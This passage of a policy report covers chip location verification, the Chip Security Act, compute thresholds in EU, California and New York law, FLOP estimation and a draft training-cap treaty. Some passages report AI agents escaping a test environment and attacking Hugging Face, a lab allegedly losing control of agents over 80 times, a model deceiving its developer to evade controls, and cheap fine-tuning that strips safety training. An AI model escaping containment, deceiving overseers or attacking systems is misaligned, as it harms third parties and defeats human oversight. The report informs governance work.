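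The main technical weakness is that the test locates the chip's key, which shows where the chip is only if nobody has copied the key. A smuggler who extracted it could put it in a cheap computer in Johor, which would answer every challenge while the chip trained models in Shenzhen. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates software-based location checks as achievable in the near term and treats large-scale spoofing as a mostly theoretical concern. This seems reasonable if a smuggler has to open up every chip separately. But if someone found a flaw that exposed the keys of a whole chip model, spoofing could quickly become easy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores fingerprinting the hardware as another way to identify chips.

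Leaving a chip disconnected from the network is much easier. The chip can still train models inside a closed data center, and the server's records show only that it did not reply. Honest owners also switch chips off, repair them and isolate them for security, so a few missing replies are little evidence of wrongdoing. A whole shipment that never replies is much more suspicious. Someone therefore has to keep a list of the chips that should reply and visit the sites where many do not.

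A valid reply also says nothing about who is using the chip, so location checks do little to enforce the November rule on rentals.

### Tests on real chips and Nvidia's software

Public evidence from real hardware is encouraging but limited. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s. Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), also mentions a demonstration on that chip. A working prototype proves that an H100 can take part in such a test, but it is weak evidence of how often chips that are where their owners say they are would fail across thousands of networks, or of how long the keys would stay secure against a smuggler with a good laboratory.

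Nvidia has used the same principle commercially. In December 2025 it had optional software that measured communication delays to Nvidia's servers and could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. TechInformed reported that Nvidia had shown the software privately to customers. Publicly, the company presented it as a way for data center operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips.

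This software is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. But only the newer two support attestation, in which the chip itself signs a statement of its identity and configuration. For Hopper chips, Nvidia has to rely more on reports from a server the customer controls. Several of the smuggling cases involved Hopper chips. Ansari notes that the H100 has secure hardware that could support signed location checks, so the limitation may be in Fleet Intelligence rather than the chip.

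On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would be compulsory for foreign neoclouds, but it gave no start date and did not list the chips covered. It said customers could use the software to prove their chips' identity and location during BIS audits. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say whether BIS would receive any data between audits. If it receives none, chips could be missing for months before officials find out.

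### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately answered technical questions about tracking with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes his account from MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

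Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone would not settle the matter, but Nvidia's later conduct supports him. Less than three weeks after his interview, the company made location software a condition for its foreign neocloud customers, and after the Senate hearing of December 3 it advertised the software as a "new piece of technology". The association still has a point about testing, because no one has run such a system at scale against people determined to cheat it, but its claim that the system is "infeasible" is much harder to defend.

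Supporters have commercial interests too. In June 2026 six companies wrote to congressional leaders that the Act would make American chip companies more competitive, because customers and manufacturers could be sure they were obeying the export rules (NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* promotes the Act and predicts that location verification would be the main technique under it. GeoComply sells location verification, so it would gain if that prediction came true.

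### Pings, audits and company statements

| Method | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | Under $1 million over several years for setup and upkeep | Seconds per test, repeatable daily | Copied keys and chips that do not answer |
| Site audit | Staff and travel for every visit | Usually weeks or months between visits | Replicas, and time to prepare for the inspector |
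| Company statement | Mostly record-keeping | As often as the company reports | Dishonest or mistaken records |

Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated the cost of pings. Ansari cites their estimate along with their view that several dozen landmark servers would be enough. The estimate does not seem to include visits to places where chips don't respond. It is small compared with staff costs. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, assumes that each additional BIS employee costs $240,000 a year. At that rate, $1 million would pay four people for about a year.

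Audits need no new technology, and an inspector can find evidence that a ping can't provide, such as signs that someone has opened a chip. But inspectors can't visit every site, and OBON, the alleged front buyer in the Super Micro case, allegedly deceived them with dummy servers. The two methods work well together because an inspector can ask each server to sign a challenge on the spot, and a replica will fail because it has no key.

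Company statements are the cheapest and the least reliable, as Nvidia's undercount of Megaspeed's chips and the charges against Super Micro's co-founder suggest.

Faster checks might also have limited the diversion alleged in the Super Micro case. OBON bought servers throughout 2024 and 2025. A rule could have required every server to answer a landmark server in Bangkok within a month of delivery. If the first deliveries had gone to China, as prosecutors allege most of OBON's purchases did, the seller would then have known within weeks that something was wrong. It could not have recovered those servers, but it could have refused the next order. The company's actual audit came only in August 2025. A ping requirement would do much less to hinder a smuggler who places a single order and disappears.

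### What the bill requires

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. The first version, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), was short and strict: within 180 days, every covered chip had to have location verification before it could leave the country. By July a revised draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed audits and company certifications as alternatives and extended the deadline to a year. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a longer text for the House's defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which gives the Commerce Department four options:

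- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organization Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a restricted country.

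Commerce may combine these methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could ask for pings in Southeast Asia but accept a statement from an American cloud company in Germany.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A method that can reliably show illegal diversion |
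| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory for license holders | Commerce may require reports when checks fail |
| Later improvements | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Study of ways to limit illegally acquired chips | Required | Removed |
| Changes to hardware | Not excluded | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them |
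| Waiver | None | Allowed, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

If the president signed this text in late December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress a report in July 2027, proposed rules in September and final rules in December. It would have until late 2028 to study stronger methods and up to two more years to require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that improvements might not arrive for four years. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, about fivefold a year, the largest training runs would by then be more than 600 times their present size. Rehman also wants the bill to call for surprise inspections, because buyers can prepare for an audit that is only "periodic". This criticism is sound, although the text does not bar Commerce from making unannounced visits.

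The wording about feasibility may matter more than the dates. Commerce must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, so a company that wants to avoid pings has a reason to argue that they were not ready in December 2026. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds would be evidence against that argument. The March committee version, which Rehman quotes, set the standard at "the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires a mechanism only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so a department that disliked tracking could recommend audits and statements and still obey the law.

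The main requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. A chip already running in a foreign data center would apparently not be covered until it moves again, so the government would learn much more about new chips than about those already abroad. Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but does not have to. Rehman thinks this record should be mandatory, since inspectors could later use it to check compliance with a treaty. The record would also list the chips that should respond to a ping.

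CBO expects the bill to add the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS and cost $12 million through 2031. Those employees would write rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. They would be far too few to audit data centers around the world, so the companies would have to do most of the checking themselves. Unless Commerce independently tested some of the results, the bill would repeat a weakness of present practice, which is relying on companies' own checks.

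### From committee to the defense bill

Huizenga tried to attach an earlier version of the act to a defense bill in August 2025 through an amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025). A week after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder in March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had made the measure more urgent. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Huizenga said that the act supported the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and that the administration had given technical help with it.

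The defense bill itself was more contentious. The House passed its version by only 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the Senate, the bill's leaders put the Chip Security Act into the manager's amendment, their package of changes, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment. Democrats then voted against starting debate because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with a Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed its own.

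The scandal over Jensen Huang's alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy gave the chip measures new momentum in November. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to include them in the defense bill, though the White House had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). On the morning of December 3, the head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*). The odds are probably better now, because later that day Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed.

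As of December 4, 2026, the negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland reports that the chip bills changed very little during negotiations, and that the Act would have Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. That choice is consistent with the June text, but details such as the waiver and the reporting duty could still differ.

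### Back doors and off switches

Opponents also fear that a tracking requirement would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have kept a spare key to the device, but only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since the Clipper chip would have let officials read private messages, whereas a ping reveals only a chip's identity and a delay. But any new software that answers outside messages gives attackers something else to exploit, and this software would run in some of the world's most valuable data centers.

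China raised a similar concern. On July 31, 2025, two months after Huizenga introduced the bill, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking but published no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

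The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" such features, which overstates the protection. The June text says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (restricting a chip outside a permitted area). The clause does not prohibit Commerce from requiring one, and another clause preserves the department's other powers under export law. A plain ban would have been easy to write and would have better addressed foreign customers' concerns.

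A system that only measures delays cannot turn a chip off, but an off switch could use some of the same parts, including the secret key and the connection to an outside server. Ansari describes "region locking", which would disable a chip when its location cannot be confirmed. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, because many governments would not accept a foreign power being able to disable their data centers. Those governments might buy from Huawei instead, if it had chips to sell. The June text allows Commerce to waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips.

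Foster has given opponents some reason to see tracking as a first step. He told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require advanced chips to have a license to operate, and a system would verify the license before a chip could connect. Refusing the license would work much like an off switch. Congress would have to pass that bill separately, but Foster's party will control the House from January.

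## Legal duties triggered by the size of a training run

Location checks help officials find out where a chip is, but do not show how large a training run it was used in. Three laws impose duties that depend on that size. The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. All three laws require developers above the threshold to assess risks, publish documents and report serious incidents, but none forbids a run of any size.

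The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report models trained with more than that amount of computation to the Commerce Department, and required owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) to report the clusters' locations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished a rule requiring regular reports. California adopted the same threshold in September 2025.

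### What each law requires

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Act then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk on other evidence, such as its number of users. Developers of designated models must test them, secure them and reduce risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

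California's SB 53 sets two tiers of duties for AI developers, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

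New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act copies California's two tiers but gives developers much less time than California does to report an incident. Large developers must also register with a new state office and help pay its running costs.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
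|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Enforceable from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who seeks penalties | The Commission | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court; the new office for registration failures |
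| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for registration failures |

The European penalty is far larger for a big company: 3% of $20 billion in annual revenue is $600 million. California's maximum is small even compared with the cost of one training run. A 10^26 run on 10,000 H100s takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. New York's legislature originally set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

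Both state laws also reserve their main penalties for large developers. A startup with little revenue but wealthy investors could pay for a 10^26 run. It would then have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but neither statute sets a fine if it doesn't.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

On August 29, 2026, within a month of gaining new powers, the Commission's AI Office sent two sets of formal information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers, including those of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name these developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

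The EU has limited capacity to enforce the AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so even by that older count the unit had roughly one person per model. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times). In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, said that officials should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

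California's biggest case so far does not depend on a compute threshold. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in October as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. His two claims, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, could apply to a business of any size, and he is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

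SB 53's reporting duty may not have covered the attack. The law defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in losses. A less harmful incident counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of those events.

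Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. A new state research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate models and help review companies' safety plans, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

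### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate uses the number of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies and adds once per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

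Take a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is 3.6 times the EU threshold but only 36% of the American one. Meta reported using slightly more, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The developer of a model this size would have to notify the European Commission but would have no duties under the California and New York thresholds.

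The estimate can also start from the hardware. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilization, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17% more than Meta's own figure. The two methods agree closely enough to show which side of a threshold this model falls on, but an error of that size could put a model near a threshold on the wrong side.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all its parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

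### What a regulator can confirm without the developer's logs

A developer's logs record which chips it used for a training run and for how long. Without those logs, a regulator can learn the most about models whose developers release the model files. Anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded model, but they have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. The developer of a closed model may keep both numbers secret.

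Analysts then have to estimate the computation from the hardware. Suppose news reports and power records indicate that a developer had 100,000 H100s, and the gap between its releases suggests a run of 60 to 120 days. At 30% to 50% utilization, the total is between 1.6 × 10^26 and 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold. With 20,000 chips, the same assumptions give a range from 3.1 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could be confident that this smaller run exceeded the EU threshold, but not that it exceeded the American one.

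Analysts can narrow the range with other clues. The price and speed of a model's answers suggest how many parameters it uses, and analysts can compare its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI has used such methods for closed models, and estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Shen and Lim plot Epoch AI's estimates against California's threshold in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. These estimates are good enough to choose whom to investigate, but a developer could easily dispute one in court.

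The Commission does not have to rely on such estimates, because it can demand documents and fine a developer for misleading answers. The states are in a weaker position. SB 53 does not require developers to submit a FLOP figure to anyone. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state's registration form to include names, addresses, owners and contacts. The new office may ask for more, and a compute estimate for each model would be an obvious thing to add. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to write a memo recording their computing assumptions, which would give investigators a document to request. Without one, investigators may have to depend on cloud providers' bills or on employees who come forward.

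California's legislators seem to have noticed the problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions, starting by January 1, 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

### Does training compute still measure capability?

Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold, as Sastry and colleagues conceded. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in about 27 months. Their estimates ranged from five to 14 months, and the pace may have changed since 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, matched or beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth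 of the compute. A European official who looked only at FLOP would have examined Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes, can greatly improve a model's abilities with little extra compute. DeepSeek applied it to the base version of V3 to make R1-Zero. This raised the model's score on a hard high school mathematics competition from 16% to 71% and took less than 4% of the chip-hours used to train V3. Other developers have used far more compute for reinforcement learning. xAI said in 2025 that it had used about as much on this stage for Grok 4 as on the first stage of training. All three laws count this compute, but an analyst who enters only the first-stage tokens into the formula above will leave it out.

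Distillation is harder to cover with a threshold. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its stronger R1 model, and the resulting model scored 73% on the same competition. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and each was used twice, the extra training took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or less than 0.02% of the EU threshold. Including Alibaba's original training, the total was still only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

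The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The final version dropped this clause. The change probably mattered little, because DeepSeek's extra training would have cost only a few thousand dollars at $2 per chip-hour, far below the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover such projects would also cover many university laboratories.

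A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 88% when it used about 172 times as much compute. The training run was the same in both cases, so any training threshold would apply equally to both. Export controls can limit this kind of improvement better than training thresholds can, because computing for longer on each question also requires chips.

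Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, raises the question of who is responsible. SB 53 adds the compute for fine-tuning to that of the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one project into stages. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so a company that lightly modifies another firm's model appears to fall outside the definition. The Commission's guidelines treat such a company as the model's new provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 400-billion-parameter example, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Dangerous changes can take far less compute. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed most of that model's refusals for less than $200.

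### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using training compute to choose which models deserve closer study, and then testing what those models can do to decide on precautions. They argue that a developer can calculate the compute before training starts, at almost no cost, so duties can apply before a dangerous model exists. A threshold also exempts small companies and researchers who could never afford such a large run. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold may soon cover the wrong models.

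Hooker is right about fixed thresholds, and DeepSeek's results have strengthened her case. But under the present laws, including a harmless model mostly just creates some paperwork, so missing a dangerous one is the more serious error. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold. California and New York have no such power, so a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would trigger no duties under their laws. The proposed treaties that would ban large runs need a much more reliable measure, because a mistake could stop a harmless project or allow a dangerous one.

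A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, far too many for 36 people to study closely. The Commission can change its threshold without a new act of Parliament, but California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature. If officials raise the threshold to keep the list short, they will miss models that are trained more efficiently.

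A voluntary federal program that Trump ordered in June 2026 classifies models by their abilities instead of the size of their training runs. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of those abilities to decide which models count as frontier models. The tests measure what officials care about, but officials can run them only once a model exists, and a developer cannot know in advance whether the program will cover its model. Using compute to select models for testing, and the tests to judge them, would avoid most of the weaknesses of each measure.

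### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The federal government may remove the American thresholds before the states have much chance to enforce them. In 2025, House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* points out that an executive order does not have the preemptive weight of an act of Congress. To cancel a state law, the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

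The task force plans to argue that state laws burden interstate commerce and violate the First Amendment. The First Amendment argument could be a real threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both work mainly by requiring companies to publish information. New York has limited its exposure to the commerce argument by covering only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, though that probably includes every major chatbot.

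Companies face some duplication. Illinois will have its own law from the start of 2027, with compulsory independent audits. Anthropic supported SB 53 early on but would prefer a consistent federal approach, according to Shen and Lim. Still, having several laws adds less work than one might expect, because California and New York use the same threshold and nearly the same definitions. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet both states' deadlines. Both states may also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if Congress or an agency writes one.

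Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for Washington to leave AI unregulated and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). His side gained ground in the November 2026 elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override weaker state laws but let states keep or add stricter ones, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump could veto the bill.

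### The White House accord

The administration's alternative is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) uses Trump's word for the approach, "self-policing".

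The accord avoids the problem of measuring compute because it covers only those who sign it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed either.

On December 3, the White House announced that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each will also aim to have its board committee review compliance by then. If the companies keep to this schedule, they will have outside auditors before New York's law takes effect. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but not to have an audit.

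How much those audits reveal will depend on the auditors. The accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who examines it and how. In September 2026, California passed rules that bar auditors with a financial interest in the company or a role in the work they are checking. But the registration system behind those rules starts in 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The governor has ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year, but those would still fall long after the accord's first audits.

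A California law, SB 53, could make some of these promises enforceable. It allows the state's attorney general to seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety plan. The state could therefore sue a company that writes the accord's audit into its plan and then skips it, but a company could avoid that risk by leaving the audit out.

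## A draft treaty to cap training runs and how it would be checked

No law in force limits the size of the models developers can train. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), building such a system with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. Many experts put the risk far lower, and the drafters admit that no government is ready to sign. But the draft contains numbers, deadlines and procedures, so readers can work out what inspectors would have to do and where they might fail.

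### The limits

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in advance |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

This limit is very strict by present standards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much computation as the ban allows, and even DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have published the weights, or trained parameters, of many of them, and nobody can recall those copies, so the draft limits further training. It also lets officials approve larger runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

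Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a facility that the government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Running at half their rated speed for 8-bit operations, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all groups above the 16-chip threshold, though Scher and colleagues concede that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be hard to find.

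The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to train a given model falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. The draft would ban or require monitoring of work on more efficient training, better AI chips and methods for training across scattered sites. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work.

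This part would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But tens of millions of people may know the basics of AI, and some of them can test an idea on a few chips.

### Why a higher cap is easier to check

Andrea Miotti and a co-author proposed a moratorium two years earlier, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Their proposal drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its main provision was a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, later suggested a limit of 10^27 FLOP in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. That is a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit and about twice Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

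A 10^24 run would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a 10^27 run. To finish a 10^27 run within nine months, a violator would need roughly 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data center. Finishing a 10^24 run in the same time would take only about 100 H100s, which would fit in a few rooms.

A low cap does provide more time. At the same pace of progress, it would be about six years before a 10^24 run could produce what a 10^27 run produces now. Scher and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous, so a high cap might take effect too late.

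The history of arms control offers some support for starting with a high cap. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because the parties could not reliably detect them. A treaty on training runs could likewise start with a cap high enough for inspectors to check, then lower it as their methods improve. Scher and colleagues accept that governments might phase in the treaty they drafted, but warn that delay gives a state more time to hide chips.

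### Two governments with a veto

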